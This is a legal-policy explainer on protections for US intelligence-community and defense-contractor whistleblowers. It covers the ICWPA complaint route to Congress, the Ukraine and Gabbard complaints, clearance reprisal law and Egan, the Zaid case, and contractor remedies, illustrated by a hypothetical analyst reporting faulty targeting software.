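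As under the reprisal laws, the analyst should therefore report the waived test and the misleading scores rather than argue that software should never identify targets. If an official told the intelligence committees that the software had passed its test, that might also have been a false statement to Congress.

The analyst could have more trouble with the phrase "intelligence activity". If an agency uses the software to produce intelligence, it will find it hard to deny that the fault concerns an intelligence activity. If only strike crews use the software, a government lawyer could call the fault a weapons problem and say that it should be raised elsewhere. The armed services committees oversee weapons, but the ICWPA procedure does not send complaints to them.

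Congress widened the definition of an urgent concern on December 23, 2022. According to DeVine, an urgent concern no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG no longer has to concern something under the DNI's authority. The first change is easy to miss in the U.S. Code because Congress repealed the law on agency inspectors general four days later and reenacted it with its October 2021 wording. The section on the DoD inspector general therefore still refers to "an intelligence activity involving classified information". PolicyRisk's notes to that section list the change as an amendment not shown in the text, while DeVine treats the definition as the same in all three statutes. The analyst can avoid this dispute by going to the ICIG, whose section has the new wording.

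### The Ukraine complaint

The first major test of the procedure was a dispute over who decides whether a concern is urgent. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to the ICIG, then Michael Atkinson, about President Donald Trump's July phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent, and on August 26 he sent it to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire. Maguire had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees but did not.

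Maguire had two reasons. The White House Counsel's Office had told him that executive privilege, a President's claimed right to withhold certain communications from Congress, covered much of the complaint. His office had also asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the complaint met the definition.

The office answered on September 3 in the Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). It concluded that the complaint did not describe an urgent concern, because the President's conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. As DeVine summarizes the reasoning, the President is not a member of the intelligence community, and his conversation with a foreign leader is not an intelligence activity. The DNI therefore had no duty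 to send the complaint to Congress.

This reading was defensible, since the definition requires an intelligence activity and a conversation between two presidents is not an obvious example of one. But the opinion also meant that executive branch lawyers could overrule the inspector general on a complaint about the President, and the employee could not ask a court to decide who was right. DeVine takes the broader view that Congress in 1998 apparently wanted to hear about alleged wrongdoing, whether or not an agency considered it urgent, as long as secrets were protected.

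Atkinson got around the obstacle by using a different part of the ICIG's statute, which requires the ICIG to notify the intelligence committees immediately of any dispute with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties and that the two cannot resolve. On September 9 he told the House committee that the complaint existed. The complaint was public by September 26, when Maguire testified before that committee. The House impeached Trump in December.

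The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) attacked Atkinson's work in a press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). ODNI said that Atkinson interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call, and never asked for its transcript. It also accused the complainant of concealing earlier contact with Democratic committee staff.

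The last charge, if accurate, bears on the complainant's candor. The others are weaker criticisms of Atkinson, because he had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and the statute does not require first-hand knowledge. The Justice Department's opinion concerned the DNI's duty to forward the complaint and did not cancel the ICIG's separate duty to report an unresolved dispute. Gabbard was also not a neutral judge of the procedure, because when she issued the release in April 2026, Democratic leaders were pressing her over a complaint about herself.

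### What Congress changed after 2019

In March 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. In December 2022 it removed the requirement that the matter fall under the DNI's authority. If someone filed the Ukraine complaint today, Justice Department lawyers could still argue that a presidential phone call is not an intelligence activity, but the ICIG's determination would prevail.

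The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, had pressed for the first of these changes in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*. It also proposed letting employees go straight to Congress, without first going through an inspector general and notifying their agency, and letting them take complaints to any other committee with jurisdiction. Congress has not adopted either proposal in the ICWPA procedure. Including other committees would have let the analyst take the targeting complaint to the armed services committees.

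The analyst's reprisal law covers disclosures to the intelligence committees and their members, so an analyst with an unclassified complaint can probably rely on it and go directly to a committee. Disclosing classified information is harder because the analyst still needs a lawful and secure way to deliver it, and under the ICWPA procedure the agency head or the DNI gives the directions for doing so.

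The 2022 reform settled the 2019 dispute in the inspector general's favor, but that helps a whistleblower only when the inspector general takes the complaint seriously. The reform did not address executive privilege or the security directions, both of which came up in the next major case.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

On May 21, 2025, an intelligence agency employee filed a complaint with the ICIG's office about Gabbard, then the DNI. The current ICIG, Christopher Fox, later described its two allegations in a letter to Congress, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. The first was that someone had restricted distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political reasons. The second was that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the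 Justice Department, also for political reasons. AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* identified that office as Gabbard's general counsel.

The intelligence report was about an intercepted phone call between two foreign nationals, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The National Security Agency had intercepted the call, in which they discussed someone close to Trump, and analysts could not tell whether the two were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard had taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the agency to send the details only to her, instead of circulating a report as usual. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing.

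On June 6, Tamara Johnson, then the acting ICIG, determined that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 9, after receiving more information, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second.

Neither finding prevented the whistleblower from going to Congress. An employee whose complaint the inspector general does not find credible may still contact the committees, and the whistleblower chose to do so. The only remaining step was for the DNI to explain how to contact them securely. Johnson's office administratively closed the complaint that month and took no further investigative steps.

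The directions did not come, although the ICIG's office asked for them "at least monthly" from June, according to Fox's letter, which CNN's Bertrand reported on in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. Fox took over after the Senate confirmed him in October and saw the complaint late that month, but he had to wait until December 1 for ODNI's top lawyer to gain access to it. On December 4 the two men raised the matter with Gabbard in person. She said she had not known about the outstanding request and promised to act as soon as possible. Later that day the lawyer told Fox that the White House Counsel would first review the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege.

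Gabbard gave her approval on January 30, 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2, and the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence the same day. Over the following days, members of the Gang of Eight read a heavily redacted copy and returned it. The group consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The complaint had taken 257 days to reach them.

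### Whether the reasons explain the delay

Fox cited the complexity of the classification, the time needed to clear ODNI's lawyers to read the complaint, changes in the office's leadership, and a 43-day government shutdown. He wrote that only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had required such tightly controlled delivery, and that officials normally brief Congress on intelligence this sensitive only orally.

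The sensitivity of the intelligence is a good reason for a slow and careful handover, and may well account for some weeks of the delay. The shutdown explains much less, because it began on October 1, 114 days after Johnson's second finding. Neither the shutdown nor the missing clearances explain the 57 days between the December 4 meeting and Gabbard's approval, since by then the lawyer could read the complaint and the DNI knew about it. The privilege review is the only stated reason that applies to that period, and the ICWPA does not mention such a review or set a limit on it.

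Bakaj pointed out that someone could have phoned Congress to say that a difficult complaint was coming. The ICIG's statute partly supports him, because its rule on unresolved disputes would arguably have let Johnson or Fox report months of unanswered requests to Congress. Atkinson had used that rule within days of the Justice Department's opinion in 2019. Public accounts of Fox's letter do not mention any such notice. An acting inspector general who had already found one allegation not credible may have seen little reason to fight the DNI.

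Gabbard said she heard about the complaint in June and thought the matter had ended when Johnson rejected it. She said the ICIG's office told her only in December that she had to review it for delivery to Congress, and that she then took "immediate action". Monthly requests to ODNI are compatible with this account if they stopped at its general counsel's office. Fox's letter includes Gabbard's statement that the former acting general counsel, Charles Newman, never informed her of the requirement. If AP's description of the second allegation is right, the request stalled in the same office that the whistleblower had accused. Her action took until January 30, which makes it harder to accept that it was "immediate".

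### A second inspector general's view

Fox disagreed with Johnson about whether the complaint was urgent. He wrote that if the same matter came to him today, he would probably find that it did not meet the definition. He argued that his office's decision to close the complaint in June without further investigation undercut the claim that it was urgent.

That argument is weak because the definition depends on how serious the alleged problem is and whether it concerns an intelligence activity, not on how quickly an inspector general's office worked on the complaint. Fox may have had better grounds that he could not discuss in public, since his letter left out the substance of the intelligence. But his view shows how the 2022 reform can work against a whistleblower. If an inspector general with sole authority wrongly finds that a complaint is not urgent, no executive branch official or court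 can correct the mistake.

It is uncertain whether an employee could still reach the committees after such a finding. According to AP, employees may go to Congress only if the inspector general considers their allegations urgent, even if not credible. On that reading, Fox's finding would have kept the complaint from Congress altogether. DeVine thinks the 1998 act lets employees inform the committees even when their agency sees no urgent concern. The statute makes the direct route depend on credibility, which favors DeVine's reading, but it limits the whole procedure to people reporting an urgent concern, which favors AP's. Because judicial review is excluded, a cautious lawyer would probably tell a client not to test the point with classified information.

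### The warning to the whistleblower's lawyer

The Gang of Eight had seen the complaint, but the whistleblower still had no directions on how to speak to the intelligence committees. Bakaj offered to meet certain lawmakers or their staff. In a letter on February 9, ODNI's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information at such a meeting. The general counsel wrote that there might be other ways to appear before Congress, "but this is not it".

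The statute lets an employee contact the intelligence committees directly only after obtaining the DNI's directions, and only if the employee follows them. A lawyer who briefed the committees about intercepted communications without those directions could commit a crime by disclosing too much. But the whistleblower had been asking for the directions since June, and the DNI, the general counsel's own client, was the official who had to give them. Bakaj wrote to the heads of the committees that he was still seeking the directions and asked the committees to help.

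### How the committee leaders read the case

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said that both inspectors general had found the complaint not credible and that the publicity was an attempt to smear Gabbard. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, wrote that the complaint looked like an effort by the President's critics to undermine him. In their favor, Johnson, who rejected the main allegation, was a career official who had become acting ICIG under President Joe Biden, so she had no evident reason to protect Gabbard. But Crawford overstated her conclusion, because she did not reject the second allegation.

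Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the redactions were too heavy for him to judge the claims. He objected mainly to the delay, and in PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* he called it "an effort to try to bury this whistleblower complaint". His House counterpart, Jim Himes, said he still had concerns about the contents and the delay.

The Republicans argued mainly about whether the complaint had merit, and Warner about whether someone had buried it. The DNI owed the whistleblower directions even if the complaint had no merit, because the direct route exists for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible. The allegations could also be false even if someone had buried the complaint. The Republicans held the majority in both chambers, and AP judged that their support for Gabbard made a further committee investigation less likely.

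On February 24, Warner and Himes wrote to Gabbard that the whistleblower still had no security directions. Gabbard's office had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the unredacted intelligence report, citing "executive privilege". Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked whether the President himself had asserted the privilege. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter.

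Warner and Himes also doubted that the privilege could apply. Press reports had named the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. The two could not confirm this, but they argued that Kushner was not a senior official whose communications the privilege might cover. There has been no public sign since then that the whistleblower received directions or that Congress obtained the report.

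### When the DNI controls a complaint about the DNI

Straight Arrow News' *Kushner cited in classified whistleblower complaint against DNI Gabbard* reports that Whistleblower Aid, which represents the complainant, accused Gabbard of stalling because the complaint was about her. Her motive remains disputed, and the public evidence is as consistent with neglect by her lawyers as with obstruction. Either way, the statute is flawed because the whistleblower could not lawfully deliver the complaint without instructions from Gabbard, the person it accused, and she could withhold them without missing a deadline.

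The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) sends a credible complaint to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who forwards it to Congress. The DNI may also forbid the ICIG to start or finish an investigation in order to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

Congress provided for conflicts of interest at only some agencies. Under the statute that covers the DoD inspector general, an agency head who has a conflict must return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the DNI and, for a defense agency, to the Secretary of Defense as well. The agency head alone decides whether a conflict exists, so the rule works only if the official with the conflict acknowledges it, which that official may be reluctant to do. The ICIG's statute has no such rule.

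An employee of one of the four defense intelligence agencies can partly avoid the problem by choosing a different inspector general. If the analyst's complaint were about the DNI, the analyst could take it to the DoD inspector general, and a Defense Department official would then have to forward it and give directions. A CIA officer could use the CIA's inspector general. These statutes give ODNI employees no such alternative. The DNI might still insist on a say if the intelligence were as closely held as the intercepted call.

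A bill in Congress would set the missing deadline. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 306 would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that they intend to contact the committees. This would help most if the inspector general could write the guidance alone. If the inspector general must first get it from the DNI, the deadline would bind the inspector general but not the DNI.

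The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, voted against it, objecting in a statement that it dropped bipartisan whistleblower protections that the committee had included in its bills for years (Gorge News Center, *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2026). The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The statute for agency inspectors general, in a copy updated on September 22, 2026, still sets no time limit for security directions.

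## What protects an intelligence employee's job and security clearance?

In 1998 an intelligence employee could follow every step of the ICWPA's new procedure for reaching Congress and still have no legal defense if the agency retaliated. Congress acknowledged in the act's findings that employees may keep quiet because they fear reprisal, but it stressed the harm to its own oversight, writing that the lack of a procedure "may have impaired the flow of information needed by the intelligence committees". That emphasis probably explains the act's design, since a secure route to the committees met Congress's need without giving employees a claim against their agencies. An employee who suffered reprisal could report it as another urgent concern, but the act did not require anyone to reverse it.

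### From a complaint route to a ban on reprisal

Congress passed the first general ban in 2010, in the law that created the ICIG's office. The ban forbids officials from punishing an employee for complaining to the ICIG, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. As DeVine notes, the law gave agencies no standards for carrying out the ban.

President Barack Obama established a procedure in October 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). In July 2014, Congress wrote the directive's protections into 50 U.S.C. 3234, which covers jobs, and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), which covers security clearances. The table shows the rules as of March 2024.

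| | PPD-19 | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Job and clearance | Job | Clearance |
| Who has protection | Federal intelligence employees with access to classified information, except at the FBI | Federal intelligence employees, except at the FBI; contractors' employees since 2018 | Federal employees across the executive branch, including the FBI's intelligence branch; intelligence contractors' employees since 2018 |
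| Which disclosures count | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | The same, except that ordinary mismanagement is enough | Much the same as section 3234 |
| Who may receive them | Supervisors up to the agency head, agency inspector general, ICIG, DNI | The same officials, plus the intelligence committees and their members | Much the same as section 3234 |
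| Who reviews a complaint | Agency inspector general, then possibly an outside panel | The same | The agency, on appeal, then possibly an outside panel |
| What the review can achieve | Recommendations that the agency head may reject | The same | An appeal within the agency, during which the employee keeps their employment status |

The 2014 statute on jobs expressly lists the intelligence committees as recipients of protected disclosures, which PPD-19 did not. The analyst who found the errors in the targeting software would therefore have had a weaker claim to protection if the analyst had gone straight to a committee member in 2013. The DNI's office brought its own rules into line with the statute in April 2016.

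PPD-19 explicitly lists an order to undergo psychiatric testing as a personnel action. An agency could use such an order to cast doubt on a whistleblower's reliability. DeVine's list of the actions in section 3234 omits these orders but includes any significant change in working conditions.

The DNI's office carries out PPD-19 through Intelligence Community Directive 120 (ICD 120). DeVine treated both directives as current in March 2024, but a President can withdraw PPD-19, and a DNI can rewrite ICD 120, without a vote in Congress. The bans in the two statutes would still apply if that happened. A service member assigned to an intelligence agency would have more protection to lose than other employees, because ICD 120 expressly protects that person's clearance and section 3341(j) does not mention members of the armed forces.

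### Why the clearance matters as much as the job

An intelligence agency can end an analyst's career without first deciding to fire them if its security office suspends their clearance. The analyst can then no longer read the intelligence they are employed to analyze. An employer may reassign or dismiss someone who loses access this way, according to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. Few jobs at an intelligence agency are open to people without a clearance, and the contractors and other agencies that would value the analyst's experience usually require one too.

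Suspending a clearance also gives the agency an apparently neutral reason to dismiss the analyst. The supervisor can truthfully say that the analyst lost the job for lack of a clearance. The dispute then shifts to why the clearance was suspended, and the reason may be in a security file that the analyst cannot see in full. An agency could easily evade a ban on retaliatory firing if the ban did not also cover clearances.

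### How the agency investigates itself

Suppose the analyst reports the waived test to the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general. Three weeks later, a supervisor moves the analyst to a records office, and the security office suspends the analyst's clearance over an old foreign trip. The analyst can dispute the move under one statute and the suspension under the other.

If an analyst claims that a transfer was reprisal, the agency's inspector general decides whether it was and may recommend a remedy, such as returning the analyst to the old post. PPD-19 requires the agency head to "carefully consider" the findings and recommendations, but not to accept them.

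An analyst appeals the loss of a clearance through a separate process within the agency. Section 3341(j) lets the analyst keep their employment status while the appeal is pending, so the agency cannot make the appeal pointless by dismissing them first. It does not restore access to classified files, so the analyst may have little work to do during the appeal.

The agency can defend the suspension by showing that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. DeVine (March 2024) gives the standard of proof as a preponderance of the evidence, which is much easier for the agency to meet than the "clear and convincing" standard that protects most civilian federal employees. The employee is still somewhat better off than the sergeant in the military example, because here the agency has to prove its defense. If the evidence about the foreign trip is evenly balanced, the agency should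 lose.

Keeping a whistleblower's identity secret can prevent reprisal, since a supervisor who doesn't know who complained doesn't know whom to punish. An inspector general may not reveal the employee's name without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable in the investigation. The ICIG may also give the name to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute. But DeVine explains that these rules bind only the inspector general handling the complaint, so they don't stop a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name from publishing it.

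### The external review panel

An analyst who has exhausted the agency's own procedures can ask the ICIG for an external review. The ICIG may convene a panel of three inspectors general, which the ICIG chairs. PPD-19 gives the panel 180 days to finish.

The main advantage of panel review is that it takes the case outside the agency accused of reprisal. However, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) may decline to convene a panel. If a panel finds reprisal, it can only recommend corrective action, which the agency head must consider but may refuse.

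PPD-19 also requires the ICIG to report each year to the intelligence committees on the findings, the recommendations and the agency heads' responses. An agency head who rejects a panel's advice may therefore have to explain why to the committees that authorize the agency's spending. This may persuade some agency heads to follow the advice, but only if the committees take an interest in the case, and the analyst cannot compel them to.

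### A complaint about lost access

In January 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) released a redacted file that gives an unusually direct view of a clearance complaint. The office released parts of 63 pages and withheld another 44 in full. John Greenewald Jr., who runs The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, had requested records about whistleblowers who reported programs connected with unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs.

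The file contains a complaint that a civilian intelligence employee of the Defense Department made through lawyers on August 2, 2022. He had earlier given the inspector general classified information in confidence. He alleged that people elsewhere in the department had learned of this and that reprisals followed. He still held a security clearance, but several agencies had suspended, canceled, delayed or denied his "compartmented" access, the extra permission a cleared person needs for particular secret programs. His lawyers argued that this violated PPD-19, section 3341 and ICD 120.

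An agency could sideline an employee less visibly than by revoking a clearance if it ended only their access to a compartmented program. An analyst who loses access to a targeting program can no longer examine its errors, even though the personnel record still shows a Top Secret clearance.

An inspector general investigating reprisal examines why officials acted, and could reject a complaint like this one without deciding that the loss of access was justified. Security officials decide whether a person can be trusted with secrets, and they can misjudge that risk without meaning to punish anyone. The released documents do not name the complainant, and the redactions hide most of what an outsider would need to judge the case.

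### *Egan* and the limits of outside review

The main obstacle for an employee who loses inside the agency and wants to go to court is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). In that case, a man lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He challenged his removal before the Merit Systems Protection Board and asked it to examine the denial as well.

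The Supreme Court held that the board could not review an agency's judgment in denying a clearance. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and an agency grants one only when this is "clearly consistent" with national security. The decision is also a prediction about whether a person might someday compromise secrets, and the Court thought an outside body without expertise could not sensibly second-guess it. The board could still check whether the agency had really denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the agency had followed the required procedures.

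*Egan* was about an administrative board, but judges have applied its reasoning to lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) traces the line that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has drawn since then. A judge may not decide whether an agency was right to distrust someone, even if the person alleges discrimination or a violation of the Constitution, as the appeals court held in *Lee*. A judge may, however, review the methods an agency uses:

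- In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the appeals court let employees challenge questions in the clearance process that they said violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves.
- In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), it allowed a claim under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, that an FBI employee had prompted a security review by knowingly reporting false information. The bar on judicial review covered the trained security staff who made the decision, but not every colleague who reported a concern to them.

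Neither case would help the analyst much. If the security office sincerely but foolishly treats the foreign trip as a risk, *Egan* protects its judgment. If the supervisor invented the trip, the facts resemble *Rattigan*, but that plaintiff sued under a civil rights statute that lets employees go to court. Section 3341(j) does not provide for judicial review or a private lawsuit. To sue, the analyst would have to show that the supervisor also violated another law that a court can enforce.

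Whether *Egan* applies also doesn't depend solely on what an agency calls its decision. The National Law Review describes *Mowery v. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* (2022), in which the CIA stopped processing a man for an assignment after a psychological evaluation. Although the CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed his religious discrimination and retaliation claims because the evaluation had assessed whether he could be trusted with secrets.

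There is a good argument for leaving the prediction to specialists, because an agency may have to act on a small risk, and a court that required proof might force it to wait until someone had leaked. But a person who wants to punish a whistleblower can present dislike as a prediction of risk. *Egan* makes this pretext hard to expose, because exposing it would require a court to ask whether the security concern was real.

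Congress might be able to change this. The Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that Congress had not clearly authorized the board to review clearance decisions, and the appeals court in *Lee* also left room for legislation restricting the executive's discretion. When Congress passed section 3341(j) in 2014, it banned retaliatory clearance decisions but did not let courts review them.

Procedural rules give employees somewhat more protection. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* describes a July 2026 decision about officers whom the CIA and the DNI's office tried to dismiss because of temporary assignments to diversity programs. The officers were not whistleblowers and did not claim a right to keep their jobs, but the Fourth Circuit held that the agencies had to follow their own regulation, which let the officers seek reassignment and appeal. Varona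 (2026), in *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*, reported that the full court refused in November to rehear the case, with only one judge in favor of rehearing. An employee facing dismissal therefore has reason to read the agency's own termination rules as well as the whistleblower laws.

### Why the lawyer may need a clearance too

An intelligence employee can tell any lawyer about a transfer, a bad evaluation or the date of an unclassified complaint, but cannot show an uncleared lawyer the classified report that explains why the agency might have retaliated. In the Defense Department case above, the lawyers therefore filed a short unclassified complaint and offered to give the details to a cleared investigator in a classified setting. A lawyer may need to read the classified material for other work, such as advising whether a passage would reveal an intelligence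 source.

Mark Zaid has represented federal employees, service members and contractors in such cases for more than thirty years, and has held a clearance for more than twenty. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower who complained about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who feared punishment for investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

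The following month DNI Tulsi Gabbard announced she had revoked his clearance. On March 22 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The agencies complied without reviewing Zaid's case individually. He then lost access to a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned away new clients whose cases involved secrets.

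Zaid sued in May 2025. On December 23, U.S. District Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce Trump's memorandum against Zaid while the case continues. The order was a preliminary injunction, so Ali decided only that Zaid was likely to win.

The judge first reasoned that *Egan* did not end the case because Zaid was challenging the refusal to give him the individual assessment that other people receive, not asking the court to decide whether he deserved a clearance. That made this a dispute about method, as in *Greenberg*. Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, and the government admitted that the agencies had followed no process.

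Ali then found that Zaid was likely to succeed on several constitutional claims. The First Amendment, which protects speech and petitions to the government, bars officials from punishing a lawyer for representing clients they dislike. The judge found that Zaid's work for such clients was the sole reason for the revocation. The government had probably also denied him due process, because it damaged his career and reputation without a hearing. Gabbard's office had announced that the people losing their clearances had "abused public trust for political purposes", whereas an unpublicized revocation does not by itself harm a person's reputation in the legal sense. The revocation also interfered with his clients' right to choose their own lawyer.

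The order was set to take effect on January 13, 2026, to leave time for an appeal (The Washington Times, 2025). The government appealed on January 6 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*), and Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* later reported that Zaid had his clearance back. But the government had told the judge that agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*). By the judge's reasoning, a new revocation after an individual assessment would be much harder to challenge.

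The Justice Department argues that the Constitution leaves access to secrets to the executive branch. At the hearing on May 14, 2026, Judge Neomi Rao asked Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, what would happen if a President revoked the orders that create the usual clearance process and then decided an individual case himself. Lowell replied that a court could still examine how the President had done it.

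Rao's question shows a weakness in the distinction between method and merits. Much of the clearance process comes from executive orders, which a President can change. If following the President's own new process were enough, a President could avoid review by rewriting the rules first. Lowell's answer avoids that result, but it brings a court closer to judging the President's reasons for distrusting a particular person, which judges are not supposed to do under *Egan* and *Lee*. The First Amendment claim is the hardest to classify as method or merits because it depends on motive.

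Even a complete victory for Zaid would do little for an analyst whose agency gives notice, hears an appeal and then upholds the suspension. An agency that follows its normal procedure is safer in court than one that skips it, even if both have the same bad motive. The analyst would benefit indirectly, by having more lawyers to choose from. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes a brief supporting Zaid that the institute, a free-speech organization, filed with other groups. The groups argue that lawyers will avoid politically sensitive clients if they can lose their clearances for taking the case.

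The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled on Zaid's appeal by mid-November 2026, so Ali's injunction remained the latest known decision on whether the government could revoke Zaid's clearance. The court was also considering Trump's orders against four law firms, which raise many of the same issues. Former Solicitor General Paul Clement said that month that he could envision the administration taking the law-firm dispute to the Supreme Court (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

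## What protection do contractors' employees have?

A private company can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason. But if an engineer on an ordinary defense contract suffers reprisal for reporting that targeting software failed a test, the engineer can sue the company for damages in federal court, before a jury.

The main statute is 10 U.S.C. 4701 (*Contractor employees*), which dates from 1986 and covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, subcontractors, and grant recipients. A nearly identical statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers most other federal contracts. Congress passed it in 2013 as a four-year pilot program and made it permanent in 2016, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

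### What an employee may report, and to whom

Both statutes protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, gross waste of public money, abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant, or a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to one. They also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the contract, so the engineer can report the misleading confidence scores even if the contract never mentioned them.

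The permitted recipients are:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress
- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a company employee whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

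In 2013, Congress extended the defense statute to protect reports made to certain company officials. Before then, it did not protect an engineer who reported a failed test only to the company's compliance office. A team leader with no responsibility for addressing misconduct may still not count as a recipient, so it is safer for the engineer to also write to the compliance office or to the official who oversees the contract.

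Neither statute protects a disclosure to the press or creates a new right to disclose classified information.

### From the complaint to a jury

An employee who suffers reprisal has three years to complain to an inspector general, which for a defense contract is the DoD inspector general. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege a violation, or repeats a case the employee has already brought elsewhere. The inspector general must report within 180 days, or up to 180 days later if the employee agrees.

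The agency head then has 30 days to deny relief or act, and may order the company to end the reprisal, reinstate the employee, pay compensatory damages including lost wages, and cover the employee's legal costs. If the company disobeys, the agency head must go to court to enforce the order. Under the defense statute, the employee may also sue to enforce it. A company that appeals must still comply unless the court suspends the order.

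If the agency head denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company in a federal district court. An extension of the investigation postpones the 210-day deadline. The employee has two years to file. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can demand a jury. The jury may see the inspector general's findings and an agency head's order denying relief, which may hurt an employee who lost at the earlier stage.

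At every stage the company bears the heavier civilian burden of proof. The table compares the defense contractor law with the military one.

| | Employee of an ordinary defense contractor | Service member |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | Three years after the reprisal | One year after learning of the action |
| Deadline for the investigation | 180 days, or up to 360 if the employee agrees | None |
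| Proof that the action would have happened anyway | Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Damages | Yes, including lost wages | None under the MWPA |
| Court | New trial, with a jury if either side wants one | Review of a records board's decision |
| Communications with Congress | Protected only on the listed subjects | Protected on any subject, if lawful |
| Threats and attempts to block contact with Congress | No express ban | Express ban |

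The service member has the advantage in the last two rows. If the operator and the engineer each wrote to a senator that the waiver was unwise, without mentioning danger or illegality, only the operator would be protected.

The contractor remedy is also limited in practice when the work is classified. An agency head can order the company to reinstate the engineer, but that order does not restore a suspended security clearance, and under *Egan* a court usually cannot review the suspension.

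### Confidentiality agreements and Congress

A company cannot make an employee give up these rights in an employment contract. A 2021 law also bars the Secretary of Defense from awarding a contract unless the company states that its confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the department's investigators. This safeguard is modest because the contracting officer may rely on the company's statement unless there is reason to doubt it.

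An executive order signed on November 20, 2026 may make companies more nervous about employees who talk to Congress. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), contractors must "immediately" tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that does not comply could lose its contract or eligibility for new ones.

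The order does not mention employees or change the whistleblower statutes. But if the engineer writes to a committee and its staff then ask the company for the test records, the company would have to report the request, and officials might guess who prompted it. Such requests will probably become more common, because Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027 and plan close oversight of federal contracts.

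### The exclusion for intelligence work

Both contractor statutes exclude the intelligence agencies. They also exclude disclosures by an intelligence contractor's employee that relate to an intelligence agency's activity, or that reveal information the employee discovered while providing services to such an agency. The intelligence community includes the intelligence branches of the armed services as well as agencies like the CIA, so these exclusions may apply to an engineer whose customer looks like an ordinary part of the Army.

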